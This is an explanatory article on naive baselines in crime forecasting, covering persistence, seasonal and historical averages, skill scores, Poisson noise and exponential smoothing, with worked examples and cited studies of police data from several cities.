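# Naive baselines for crime forecasts: whether last week's crime rate matches sophisticated models, and how to judge forecast skill

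## What is a naive baseline for a crime forecast?

A crime forecast estimates how much crime a place will have over a coming period, or which places will have the most. Police departments use forecasts to decide where to send patrols and to judge whether crime is rising or falling. The methods range from spreadsheet averages to neural networks. A naive baseline is a forecast that applies a fixed, simple rule to past counts alone, such as predicting that next week will have as many burglaries as this week. Researchers compare more elaborate methods with this baseline because the added complexity is worthwhile only if it makes forecasts more accurate.

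A crime forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, is usually short. *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting* (Gorr and Olligschlaeger, 2002), a study of Pittsburgh for the US Department of Justice, argued that one month ahead is enough for many police purposes because departments can move most of their resources immediately.

### Two tasks under one name

Some crime forecasts predict a count for an area, such as the number of burglaries a precinct will record next month. For example, *Signed Matrix Thinning and Projection Estimation for Integer-Valued Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers criminal damage, battery and theft in four Chicago police districts, and holds back 109 of 541 observations to test its forecasts. It models the change from one period to the next instead of the count itself, so the simplest baseline is a forecast of zero change.

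Other forecasts rank small places. The forecaster divides a city into a grid of cells and flags the few that should have the most crime, the hot spots. Teams did this for Portland, Oregon, in a 2017 contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. A square cell could be at most 600 feet on a side, and the flagged cells together could cover no more than 0.75 square miles of the 148 that the Portland police serve, according to *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018). The simplest score for such a map is the hit rate, the share of all crimes that fall inside the flagged cells. A variant of the task is to predict yes or no for each cell. For example, *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) forecasts whether a small cell will have any crime in a given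 period.

A model that ranks cells well may not predict totals well, and vice versa. If a model doubled the true count in every cell, it would rank the cells perfectly but predict twice the true total. Another model might get the city's total right but put the crimes in the wrong cells.

### Four simple rules

Write y(t) for the count in week t, the latest week on record, and F(t+1) for the forecast of the week after.

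- **Persistence** repeats the latest count: F(t+1) = y(t). Forecasters also call it the naive, no-change or random-walk forecast.
- **Seasonal naive** repeats the count from the same week a year earlier: F(t+1) = y(t+1−52). With monthly data the lag is 12, and Gorr and Olligschlaeger call the rule "naive lag 12".
- **Historical average** takes the mean of the whole record: F(t+1) = [y(1) + … + y(t)] / t. Meteorologists call the equivalent forecast climatology.
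- **Moving average** takes the mean of the last k weeks only: F(t+1) = [y(t) + … + y(t−k+1)] / k.

Suppose that a precinct records 15, 10, 13, 14, 7, 10, 9 and 18 burglaries over eight weeks, and that in the week matching week nine a year earlier it recorded 16. (The numbers are invented, and eight weeks stand in for what would normally be years of history.) The rules then give these forecasts for week nine:

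| Baseline | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | latest count | 18 |
| Seasonal naive | same week last year | 16 |
| Historical average | 96 / 8 | 12 |
| Four-week moving average | (7 + 10 + 9 + 18) / 4 | 11 |

The forecasts differ by as much as seven burglaries because each rule assumes something different about how crime changes over time. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, explains when three of these rules give the best forecast available. The historical average is best when counts vary randomly around a fixed level. Persistence is best when the series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The seasonal naive forecast is best when each value equals the one a season earlier plus random noise. The moving average suits a level that drifts slowly.

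These conditions limit what modelling can add. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that if a series is a random walk, no complex method can predict it better than persistence, and any model that appears to do so does so by chance.

The forecaster can also use any of the four rules to rank cells, by applying the rule to each cell separately and flagging those with the highest results.

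### Measuring error and skill

Suppose week nine has 10 burglaries. The error is the forecast minus the actual count, so the persistence forecast of 18 has an error of 8. The absolute error ignores the sign and is also 8, and the squared error is 64. The percentage error is the absolute error divided by the actual count, or 80 percent. The moving average forecast of 11 has an absolute error of 1, a squared error of 1 and a percentage error of 10 percent. Analysts average these errors over many forecasts to get the mean absolute error, the mean squared error (often with its square root taken) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

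The choice of error measure affects which forecast looks best. Squaring the errors makes a miss of 8 count 64 times as much as a miss of 1. According to the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a method tuned to minimise absolute error forecasts the median, while one tuned to minimise root mean squared error forecasts the mean. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advised against using mean squared error, though it remains common. Percentage errors let an analyst compare a busy precinct with a quiet one, but they can't be calculated when the actual count is zero, because the formula divides by that count.

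Week nine alone settles very little. Had it brought 17 burglaries, persistence would have missed by one and the moving average by six. A fairer comparison covers several weeks, and the invented series allows one for weeks five to eight:

| Week | Burglaries | Persistence | Error | Four-week average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | −3 | 11 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
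| 8 | 18 | 9 | −9 | 10 | −8 |

The squared errors of persistence average 35, and those of the moving average 26.25. The skill score turns such a pair into one number:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error) = 1 − (26.25 / 35) = 0.25

So the moving average removes a quarter of the squared error of persistence. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast matches the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. Crime forecasts can't reach 1 in practice, because crime counts vary partly at random. The formula is a special case of the one in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary*, which divides the model's gain over the reference forecast by the gain a perfect forecast would make. The general formula reduces to the one above because a perfect forecast has zero error.

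Readers can interpret a skill score only if they know which baseline and error measure it uses. The same four weeks give a skill of 0.25 with squared errors and 0.15 with absolute errors. Adding week nine, which had 10 burglaries, raises the squared-error skill to 0.48, so a score based on four or five weeks proves little.

### Why an error figure is not enough

Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its skill. Accuracy is how close the forecast was to what happened, and skill is how accurate it was compared with an unskilled reference such as persistence or climatology. The distinction matters, according to the verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, since a forecast can be accurate merely because the weather was easy to predict.

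It is easy to predict which places will have the most crime, because busy places stay busy. Suppose three precincts average 40, 12 and 2 burglaries a week, and next week they record 44, 10 and 3. A forecast that repeats the historical averages misses every change, yet its correlation with the outcome is 0.995. A neural network with the same correlation might have learned a great deal about burglary, or only the three averages. Neither the correlation nor an average error of two or three burglaries shows which, so the network has to be compared with the historical average. Armstrong's list of things to avoid when testing forecasts includes R-square, the squared correlation that many studies report first.

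The same problem affects maps. Readers can't judge whether a hit rate of 30 percent is impressive without knowing the hit rate from simply predicting crime in last year's busiest cells.

Researchers in the wider field of forecasting treat comparison with a naive baseline as a minimum requirement. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey, says that every new method should be compared with naive methods such as the random walk and with standard statistical methods. It also warns that researchers may choose competitors or test data that favor their own method. The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* says that a new method that cannot beat the simple ones "is not worth considering". Many forecasts fail this test. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study of several businesses by Morlidge, who found that half of their forecasts did not improve on persistence. Hewamalage and colleagues complain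 that even papers in leading machine-learning venues regularly use inadequate benchmarks.

### The baselines as police practice

Another reason to include these rules in crime forecasting is that police already use them. A new model competes with a department's current practice, much of which amounts to a naive baseline.

The earliest forecasting tools were pin maps. Flaxman and colleagues recount that officers marked the previous week's crimes on a wall map and judged by eye where they clustered. This method applies persistence to places, and computer mapping kept much the same logic. In *Forecasting the Future of Predictive Crime Mapping*, a review from the early 2000s, Groff and La Vigne found that the most common method in police departments was still to assume that past hot spots would remain hot spots. They doubted that a week of data was enough. An earlier study by Spelman had found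 that one month of past crime predicted little better than chance, while a full year predicted with 90 percent accuracy. Spelman looked only at high schools, housing projects, subway stations and parks, so the figures may not hold for a whole city.

In CompStat, a system that began in the New York City Police Department (NYPD), commanders meet regularly to review recent crime figures. According to Gorr and Olligschlaeger, most departments with such meetings compare a month's crime count with the count from the same month a year earlier, so they use the seasonal naive forecast as the expected level.

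The NYPD still compares each week's crime figures with those from the same week a year earlier. Its *CompStat Citywide* (2026) lists 167 burglaries for the week of 2 to 8 February, down 23 percent from 217 in the same week of 2025. As a forecast, the 2025 figure would have been 50 too high. The report also lists 726 burglaries for the 28 days up to 8 February, so the first three of those four weeks had 559, or about 186 a week. A forecast from that recent average would have missed by only 19. The recent average was also closer for murder, robbery, felony assault and grand larceny, while the 2025 figure was closer for rape and car theft.

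This example covers one week in one city, but it shows why the choice of baseline matters. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025), a study of weekly counts of terrorist incidents, uses the seasonal naive forecast as its minimum performance threshold. When the level has shifted since last year, as it had for burglary in New York, a model can beat that forecast just by adjusting to the new level, which a moving average also does. A careful study therefore reports several baselines and compares the model with the best of them.

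In a single precinct, the yearly comparison becomes erratic. The NYPD's *CompStat 28th Precinct* (2025) lists four robberies for 20 to 26 October against one a year earlier, an increase of 300 percent. Over the 28 days ending 26 October, robberies were down 22 percent, from nine to seven.

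## Why is last week's count a noisy guide to next week's?

The 300 percent rise in robberies in New York's 28th Precinct was from one robbery in one week to four in another. If the risk had been the same in both weeks, each of the five robberies would have been equally likely to fall in either, and a split at least that uneven would have occurred 37.5 percent of the time.

Statisticians separate the count from the underlying rate, which is the expected number of crimes in a place and period. The rate depends on conditions such as how many homes are empty during the day and how many burglars are active nearby. Nobody can observe the rate directly, so the police see only the count, which varies around the rate by chance. If crimes happen independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and this chance variation is called Poisson noise. The variance of the count (its average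 squared distance from the mean) equals the rate.

A precinct with an underlying rate of 4 burglaries a week therefore has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. It records between two and six burglaries in about four weeks out of five. Its count can rise from two burglaries one week to seven the next without any change in the underlying rate.

The eight weekly counts for the invented precinct in the previous section have a variance of 13, which is close to what Poisson noise around a constant rate of 12 would produce.

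### When the rate is constant

Let L be a constant underlying rate. Persistence copies the noise in last week's count into the forecast, and next week's count then adds noise of its own. The two are independent, so their variances add up:

mean squared error of persistence = L + L = 2L

An average of the past n weeks contains much less noise, because high and low weeks partly cancel. Its variance is L/n, and next week's count again adds L:

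mean squared error of the average = L/n + L = L(1 + 1/n)

With L = 4, the results are:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Skill over persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 8 | 0% |
| Average of 4 weeks | 5 | 37.5% |
| Average of 13 weeks | 4.31 | 46% |
| Average of 52 weeks | 4.08 | 49% |
| The underlying rate itself | 4 | 50% |

Even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly would have an error of 4, since nobody can predict the noise. The skill column is the same for any L. So if a study reports that its neural network removed 49 percent of the squared error of persistence, the network may have learned only the average. (With root mean squared error, the same forecast would show a skill of 29 percent.)

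Noise also makes weekly rankings of cells unreliable. If two cells have underlying rates of 4 and 2 burglaries a week, the quieter cell records more burglaries than the busier one in 15 percent of weeks and ties with it in another 12 percent. Over a full year, the quieter cell almost never has the higher total.

In Auckland, New Zealand, the average beat persistence, but by less than these formulas predict. The blog post *Can You Beat Last Month?* compared three baselines on monthly counts in grid cells over the six months to January 2026. For theft, the root mean squared error was 2.95 for a 36-month average, 3.18 for persistence and 3.42 for the seasonal naive forecast, which did worst because crime had fallen since the year before. For burglary, the figures were 0.84, 0.91 and 0.97. The mean squared error of persistence was therefore 16 percent higher than the average's for theft and 17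 percent higher for burglary. If the underlying crime rates had been constant, it would have been 95 percent higher, so the rates had probably changed.

### When the rate changes

When the crime rate changes over time, last week's count has some predictive value, because a high count may mean that the rate has gone up. The lag-one correlation, r, measures this value by correlating each week's count with the following week's count in the same place. Let V be the variance of that place's counts over time, including both noise and changes in the rate, and assume that the long-run mean is stable and known.

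Now consider a forecast that starts from the mean and moves a fraction w of the way towards the last count. Its mean squared error is (1 + w² − 2wr)V. This one formula covers three forecasts:

- Persistence moves all the way (w = 1), and has an error of 2(1 − r)V.
- The historical average doesn't move (w = 0), and has an error of V.
- The best blend moves by r, so the forecast is r times the last count plus (1 − r) times the mean. Its error is (1 − r²)V.

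Persistence beats the average only if 2(1 − r) is less than 1, so r must exceed 0.5. The blend beats both whenever r is between 0 and 1. The table gives the errors as multiples of V.

| r | Persistence | Historical average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

If a precinct's mean is 12, its latest count is 18 and r is 0.25, the blend forecasts 13.5, treating a quarter of the jump as lasting and the rest as noise. The Auckland errors imply an r of about 0.4, or somewhat less if falling crime made the 36-month average too high.

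Meteorologists have long known that a blend of climatology (the long-run average) and persistence (the latest observation) is more accurate than either alone. Allan Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that the results had been in the literature for some 30 years with almost no effect on practice. Forecasters generally agreed that a skill score should use the most accurate naive method as its reference, yet they kept using climatology or persistence alone. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to drop if the blend became the reference.

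At r = 0.5, for example, a model with an error of 0.7V has a skill of 30 percent against either persistence or the average, but only 7 percent against the blend.

Some fields have since adopted the blend as a baseline. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined climatology, persistence and the recent monthly trend to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They deliberately left out physical modelling, so a physical model has to beat their scheme to show that its physics helps. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) recommends the same kind of blend because it is easy to set up and needs no training, but notes that the plain average is often the best forecast when the correlation is close to zero.

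### Busy places and changing places

The formulas above describe one place over time. Crime studies usually pool many places, and a pooled correlation can be high even if no place's crime rate ever changes.

Suppose that cell A has a constant rate of 20 burglaries a week and cell B a constant rate of 2. Within each cell r is zero, so last week's count carries no information about next week's beyond what the average provides. But if an analyst plots every pair of successive weeks from both cells on one chart, the correlation is 0.88, simply because A is always busier than B. The mean squared errors show what this does to a comparison:

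| Forecast | Cell A | Cell B | Both cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall mean, 11, for both cells | 101 | 83 | 92 |
| Persistence | 40 | 4 | 22 |
| Each cell's own average | 20 | 2 | 11 |

Persistence has a skill of 76 percent against the overall mean but minus 100 percent against each cell's own average. The historical average is therefore a fair baseline only if the analyst calculates it separately for each cell.

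Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the same effect with an imaginary planet with two small islands. They simulated 40,000 days for each island and drew both the temperatures and the forecasts at random from that island's own climate, so the forecasts had no skill. Yet when they pooled the islands, three standard scores showed positive skill, and this apparent skill grew with the difference between the islands' average temperatures. When the difference was very large, almost any forecast looked nearly perfect, which made it hard to tell a good one from a mediocre one. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each place separately and then averaging the scores.

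Crime rates differ widely between places. In *Can We Predict Long-term Community Crime Problems?*, Taylor, Ratcliffe and Perenzin (2015) studied 1,771 census block groups in Philadelphia, typically of four city blocks each. In 2009 the groups averaged 4.76 robberies, with a standard deviation of 5.07. The variance was more than five times what Poisson noise would produce if all groups shared one rate. If each group had its own constant rate, differences between groups would account for about 80 percent of the variance, and counts from successive years would correlate at about 0.8 even though no rate had changed.

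Differences between places can also distort estimates of how much one crime leads to another. *An Extended Laplace Approximation Method for Bayesian Inference of Self-Exciting Spatial-Temporal Models* (2017) fitted a model to 9,237 violent crimes in 77 Chicago neighbourhoods during 2015. It estimated that each violent crime adds about 0.5 expected crimes in the same neighbourhood the following week, and interpreted these as copycat attacks or retaliation. However, the model allows for lasting differences between neighbourhoods only through their population. Austin, West Garfield Park and North Lawndale, all with high poverty, had more violence than it predicted. In such places, last week's count partly reflects a permanently high rate that the model leaves out, so the true effect is probably smaller than 0.5.

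### Clustering adds both noise and signal

A Poisson model treats crimes as independent, but some aren't. *Predictive Modeling Combining Short and Long-Term Crime Risk Potential* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Perenzin, 2016) describes near repeats, in which one crime changes the chance of another close by and soon after. A burglar may return to a street where stealing was easy, or a shooting victim's friends may retaliate. Criminologists call this the boost hypothesis.

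The timing of such clusters determines whether they help a forecaster. Suppose burglaries always come in pairs, averaging two pairs a week.

If both burglaries of a pair fall in the same week, the mean count is 4 but the variance is 8, twice the Poisson value. The pairs make every forecast less accurate and don't help predict next week's count. If the second burglary always comes a week after the first, the variance stays at 4 and the lag-one correlation is 0.5. Repeating last week's count is then as accurate as forecasting the average, and a blend of the two has a quarter less squared error than either. Real near repeats are much less regular, so they produce some extra variance and a weaker correlation.

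Near repeats are hard to count because a street with a permanently high risk also produces burglaries close together. Ratcliffe and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Philadelphia, using two-week forecasts of robbery and burglary in cells 500 feet square. The model with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity used the previous year's crime, demographic data and an adjustment for near repeats. The adjustment improved the model, but long-term crime levels and demographics had more influence.

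In an earlier test on burglary, which Flaxman and colleagues cite, a model that used near repeats had to flag 1.3 percent of the area to catch 10 percent of the following week's burglaries. A kernel density estimate, which spreads each past crime over its surroundings and adds up the results, had to flag 2 percent. To catch 25 percent of burglaries, the near-repeat model had to flag 5 percent of the area and the kernel density estimate 6.5 percent. The gain is useful for planning patrols, though the simpler map already captured most of the pattern.

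### Measured correlations

In small areas, week-to-week correlations can be close to zero. *Spatio-Temporal Low Count Processes with Application to Violent Crime Events* (Aldor-Noiman, Brown and colleagues, 2013) covers 418 weeks of violent crime in the 188 census tracts of Washington, D.C. The researchers calculated the lag-one correlation separately for each tract, which avoids the pooling problem. Most of the correlations were within about 0.1 of zero, the range expected from chance alone in a series of that length. They weren't seasonally adjusted, and the researchers expected adjustment to bring them even closer to zero. For a tract with a correlation of 0.1, persistence has 1.8 times the squared error of the average, and the blend improves on the average by 1 percent.

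The same study tested forecasts one week ahead during 2008. The average of past counts had a root mean squared error of 0.970. A model that combined each tract's rate with a seasonal effect and last week's count had an error of 0.924, but the standard errors (0.017 and 0.037) are too large to rule out chance. A more elaborate model also pooled data from tracts with similar rates. After weeks without any violent crime, its error was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the average. Because the correlations were so weak, this improvement probably came more from the seasonal effect and the pooled data than from last week's count.

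Larger areas show somewhat more short-term dependence. In *Negative-binomial ensemble filtering for discrete-time Hawkes network reconstruction*, Santitissadeekorn (2026) analysed daily property crime in 16 Chicago community areas from 2021 to 2024. The areas averaged 6.1 crimes a day. After removing the effects of season and weekday, the study found a median correlation of 0.23 between one day and the next. At that correlation, persistence has 1.54 times the squared error of the average, and the blend has 5 percent less squared error than the average.

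In the downtown Loop, the correlation was 0.65, high enough for persistence to give the better forecast. But some of the largest surges there came on consecutive days in late July, when Grant Park hosts a festival, so an analyst could predict them from the festival dates without using yesterday's count.

Near repeats, which Santitissadeekorn mentions as a known feature of property crime, may explain part of the correlation in the other areas but are unlikely to explain all of it. The correlation between one area's count and a different area's count the next day was nearly half as strong as the correlation within an area, which suggests that the areas share some influences. The seasonal pattern came from 2015 and 2016 data, so any later drift in the level of crime would also raise the correlation. Once the model had accounted for recent crime, the remaining variance was between 1.01 and 1.62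 times the mean, depending on the area, so in some areas the remaining variation was almost pure Poisson noise.

### Larger areas and longer horizons

Poisson noise shrinks relative to the count as counts grow. Its standard deviation is the square root of the rate, so it is 50 percent of a rate of 4 and 5 percent of a rate of 400. At 30 crimes a month, a threshold that comes up again with precinct totals, it is 18 percent.

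This changes the contest between persistence and the average. If the rate moves slowly, r is roughly the share of the variance that comes from movement of the rate:

r ≈ (variance of the rate) / (variance of the rate + mean count)

Suppose that the rate drifts with a standard deviation of 10 percent of its mean. The correlation then depends on the size of the counts:

| Mean weekly count | Noise, as a share of the mean | Approximate r |
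|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.8 |

A drift in the crime rate that is obvious in a city's counts can be lost in the noise of a small cell's. New York recorded 50 fewer burglaries in a week than a year earlier. Poisson noise would give the difference between two such weeks a standard deviation of only about 20, so that drop deserves more attention than the 28th Precinct's robberies.

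The table assumes that a large area's rate moves by the same percentage as a small one's. It may move less, because changes in separate neighbourhoods partly cancel, although citywide changes such as the seasons don't. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues could hardly see the seasonal cycle in single Washington tracts, but it was plain in the city's monthly totals. In Chicago, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) estimated that daily crime counts stay correlated for about 15 days, although the seasons may account for part of this. By that estimate, a year of daily counts contains only about 12 independent observations.

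The average does better relative to persistence as the forecast horizon grows. For a forecast several weeks ahead, the error formulas still hold if r is the correlation between counts that many weeks apart, which usually shrinks as the gap grows. If r starts at 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor each week, it is 0.51 after three weeks and 0.41 after four, so persistence beats the average up to three weeks ahead and loses from the fourth. The same pattern appears in weather forecasting. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes that persistence beats climatology (the historical average) at short range, but its root mean squared error eventually levels off at √2 times that of climatology. Its mean squared error is then twice that of climatology, the same ratio as for a crime count with a constant rate.

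Seasonal changes can make persistence forecasts even less accurate. In the Chicago areas that Santitissadeekorn studied, the seasonal peak in mid-August was about 52 percent above the low in mid-February, so a February count used as a forecast for August would be about a third too low.

When crime counts are small, the correlation between two weeks' counts often doesn't shrink by a constant factor with each extra week between them. If the underlying rate changes slowly and the counts are very noisy, the correlation is already low after one week and then declines only gradually. The count from three weeks ago is then almost as informative as last week's, so a forecaster does better by averaging several recent weeks, for example with exponential smoothing, which gives newer counts more weight.

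## How much should past counts be smoothed to make a forecast?

Averaging past counts makes a forecast less noisy but slower to respond when the underlying rate changes. A two-week average follows changes quickly but stays noisy, while a two-year average is steady but may be out of date. The best averaging period depends on how quickly the rate changes and how noisy the counts are.

Engineers call such an average a low-pass filter because it keeps slow changes in a series and damps fast ones. This suits crime counts because the underlying rate usually changes slowly, while Poisson noise is independent from week to week.

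### Two ways to average the past

A k-week moving average gives each of the last k weeks a weight of 1/k and ignores everything older. Exponential smoothing uses the whole past but gives older weeks less weight. It needs only the latest count and the previous forecast:

F(t+1) = a · y(t) + (1 − a) · F(t)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.2, each new forecast moves a fifth of the way from the old forecast towards the latest count. For the invented precinct from the first section, we can use the average of the first four weeks, 13, as the forecast for week five. Applying the rule week by week then gives a forecast of 10.95 for week eight. The count that week was 18, so the forecast for week nine is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 10.95, or about 12.4.

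Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly shows that the latest week has weight a, the week before it a(1 − a), the week before that a(1 − a)², and so on. At a = 0.2, the weights for the latest four weeks are 20, 16, 12.8 and 10.2 percent.

If the counts are independent and equally noisy, the variance of a weighted average is the variance of one count times the sum of the squared weights. For a k-week moving average, that sum is 1/k. For exponential smoothing, it is a² + a²(1 − a)² + …, which adds up to a/(2 − a), as Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* shows. At a = 0.2 the sum is 1/9, so exponential smoothing removes as much noise as a nine-week moving average.

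The two filters also use data of the same average age, four weeks. If the latest week has age zero, the average age is (k − 1)/2 weeks for a moving average and (1 − a)/a weeks for exponential smoothing, so a weight of a corresponds to a moving average of (2 − a)/a weeks. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, counts age from the week being forecast, which adds one week to both averages, but also pairs nine periods with a weight of 0.2.

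The filters differ in detail. The next table shows how much of a regular cycle's swing survives each of them.

| Length of cycle | Nine-week moving average | Exponential smoothing, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 95% | 88% |
| 13 weeks | 38% | 42% |
| 4 weeks | 11% | 16% |
| 2 weeks | 11% | 11% |

Both keep most of the yearly cycle and remove most of the week-to-week noise. But the smoothed yearly cycle lags the actual one by about four weeks, so forecasters often handle seasonality separately.

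Suppose the underlying rate jumps from 20 burglaries a week to 30 and stays there. Exponential smoothing covers 20 percent of the jump after one week, 49 percent after three and 67 percent after five. The moving average covers a ninth of the jump each week, so it reaches 11, 33 and 56 percent at the same points. It trails exponential smoothing for seven weeks, moves ahead in week eight and covers the whole jump by week nine, when exponential smoothing has covered 87 percent.

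Smoothing makes a forecast slower to respond to change, but it can help an analyst notice a moderate one. Factories use exponential smoothing to trigger an alarm when the smoothed value is more than about three of its standard deviations from the target. For a precinct averaging 20 burglaries a week, the smoothed value has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the upper limit is 24.5. After the jump to 30, the expected smoothed value passes that limit in the third week. An alarm based on single weekly counts would need a limit of 33.4, and a week at the new rate has only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding it.

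Nau prefers exponential smoothing partly because a moving average drops old data abruptly. If one unusual week brings 18 extra burglaries, the nine-week average rises by two, stays up for nine weeks and then falls by two, even though nothing new has happened. With exponential smoothing the effect fades gradually. One disadvantage is that the unusual week initially adds more to the forecast, 3.6 burglaries instead of two.

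### The best weight when the rate drifts

Exponential smoothing began as a rule of thumb. The economist Milton Friedman used it in 1956 to describe how consumers forecast their income, arguing only that it was plausible. In 1960 John Muth worked out the conditions under which it is the best forecast that a weighted sum of past values can give. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* restates the result with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

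Muth's conditions fit a slowly changing crime rate fairly well. Under these conditions, the underlying rate follows a random walk, taking a small random step with variance Q each week, and the count equals the rate plus independent noise with variance R. The filter uses P, the variance of the forecaster's error in estimating the rate just before a new count arrives.

1. The new count differs from the forecast partly because the forecaster was wrong about the rate (variance P) and partly because of noise (variance R). The best weight on the difference is the first part's share, a = P/(P + R).
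2. Using the count reduces the error variance from P to (1 − a)P.
3. The rate then takes another step, which raises the variance to (1 − a)P + Q.
4. After enough weeks the loss and the gain balance, so P = (1 − a)P + Q, which means aP = Q.

Write q for Q/R, the drift variance divided by the noise variance. Combining steps 1 and 4 gives a²/(1 − a) = q, and solving for a gives

a = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

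Suppose a precinct averages 20 burglaries a week and its underlying rate drifts by about one burglary a week. With Poisson noise, R = 20 and Q = 1, so q = 0.05 and the formula gives a = 0.20. The error variance P is 5, so the smoothed forecast has a mean squared error of P + R = 25, or a root mean squared error of 5.0. Persistence has a mean squared error of Q + 2R = 41, or a root mean squared error of 6.4. Even someone who knew next week's rate exactly would have a root mean squared error of 4.5.

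For any other weight, the mean squared error is R + (Q + a²R)/(a(2 − a)). In the same precinct this gives:

| Weight a | Matching moving average | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (persistence) | 1 week | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 weeks | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | about 6 weeks | 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 9 weeks | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 19 weeks | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 39 weeks | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | 99 weeks | 6.7 |

Any weight between 0.1 and 0.4 gives an error within about 3 percent of the lowest, so the forecaster needs only a rough idea of q. A plain nine-week moving average is nearly as good, with an error of 5.1.

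Nau also found that a range of smoothing weights worked about equally well, in a series of 99 observations that fluctuated around a changing level. The root mean squared error was 122 for persistence, 121 for the overall mean, 102 for the best of four moving averages (over five periods), and 98 for exponential smoothing at its best weight, 0.3. Weights of 0.2 and 0.5 had errors less than 3 percent higher, and Nau advises against choosing between weights on such a small difference. These errors come from the same data used to set the weight, so they make the best weight look slightly more accurate than it is.

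Persistence and the historical average are the two ends of this range. If the drift is much larger than the noise, q is very large and a approaches 1, which is persistence. If the rate never changes, q is zero, and the best weight on the latest count after t weeks is 1/t, which gives the average of the whole record. Neither extreme suits the precinct above, where an average of the last 52 weeks would have an error of 6.2, almost as large as that of persistence, and an average of the last two years would have an error of 7.4.

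The best weight rises with the size of the counts, because larger counts are less noisy relative to their mean. If the rate drifts by 5 percent of its mean each week, the results are:

| Mean weekly count | q | Best weight a | Matching moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 28 weeks |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 9 weeks |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 weeks |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.85 | just over 1 week |

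Under Muth's conditions, the same smoothed value is the best forecast for every horizon, because nobody can tell which way the random walk will go. But the expected error grows with the horizon, and in the precinct with 20 burglaries a week it rises from 5.0 at one week to 5.3 at four weeks and 6.1 at thirteen weeks.

The random walk is a convenient assumption, but it fails over long periods because it lets the crime rate drift without limit, while real rates often return towards a familiar level. Where the long-run mean is stable, a forecaster can do better by also pulling the forecast towards it, as the blend in the previous section does. The assumption also doesn't fit abrupt changes, such as the closure of a large nightclub, and a filter tuned to slow drift will take weeks to adjust to them.

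### Setting the weight and the seasons

In practice nobody knows q, so forecasters usually run exponential smoothing through the past record with many weights and keep the one with the smallest errors. In *The CrimeStat Time Series Forecasting Module*, Gorr and Olligschlaeger describe a program for police analysts that automatically chooses the weight to minimise the sum of squared errors one week or one month ahead. For simple exponential smoothing, it finds a single weight from the series for the whole jurisdiction and applies it to every district. Based on the table above, a weight tuned to citywide totals could be too high for a small district, though Gorr and Olligschlaeger report that the chosen weight is usually fairly small.

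The program divides each count by a seasonal factor to remove the seasonal pattern before smoothing. It then multiplies the smoothed level by the coming month's factor to get the forecast. If the smoothed level is 12 and July's factor is 1.25, the forecast for July is 15.

Gorr and Olligschlaeger generally recommend calculating seasonal factors from the whole jurisdiction, because single data points have too much influence on a district's own factors. Suppose a district has four burglaries a month and three years of data, the minimum the program accepts. July's factor then rests on about 12 burglaries, with Poisson noise of 29 percent. Pooling 100 such districts gives 1,200 burglaries and reduces the noise to 3 percent. Pooling reduces accuracy only where a district's seasonal pattern differs from the city's, as in Chicago's Loop with its summer festival. Exponential smoothing with pooled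 seasonal factors was the best forecasting method tested in a study of six million police records from Pittsburgh and Rochester, New York, summarised by the National Institute of Justice.

The program also offers Holt smoothing, which tracks a trend as well as a level and extends that trend into the future. Estimating a trend adds noise, so it helps only when crime is clearly rising or falling. In Nau's example, adding a trend barely changed the one-step error, from 98 to 99.

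Smoothing delays the forecast's response to change, so the program includes an alarm called the Trigg tracking signal. It divides recent forecast errors by their usual size and flags a district when the ratio passes a threshold. The default settings put 90 percent of the weight on the latest error and use a fairly low threshold, because Gorr and Olligschlaeger expect most departments to prefer a false alarm to a missed surge.

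### Borrowing strength across cells

For very small places, forecasters supplement smoothing over time with information from other cells, because a new estimate of a cell's rate would take years to form from its own counts. A cell that averages one burglary every ten weeks records none in nine weeks out of ten. If its rate drifts by 5 percent a week, the best weight on the latest week's count is less than 0.02, which amounts to averaging more than two years of data.

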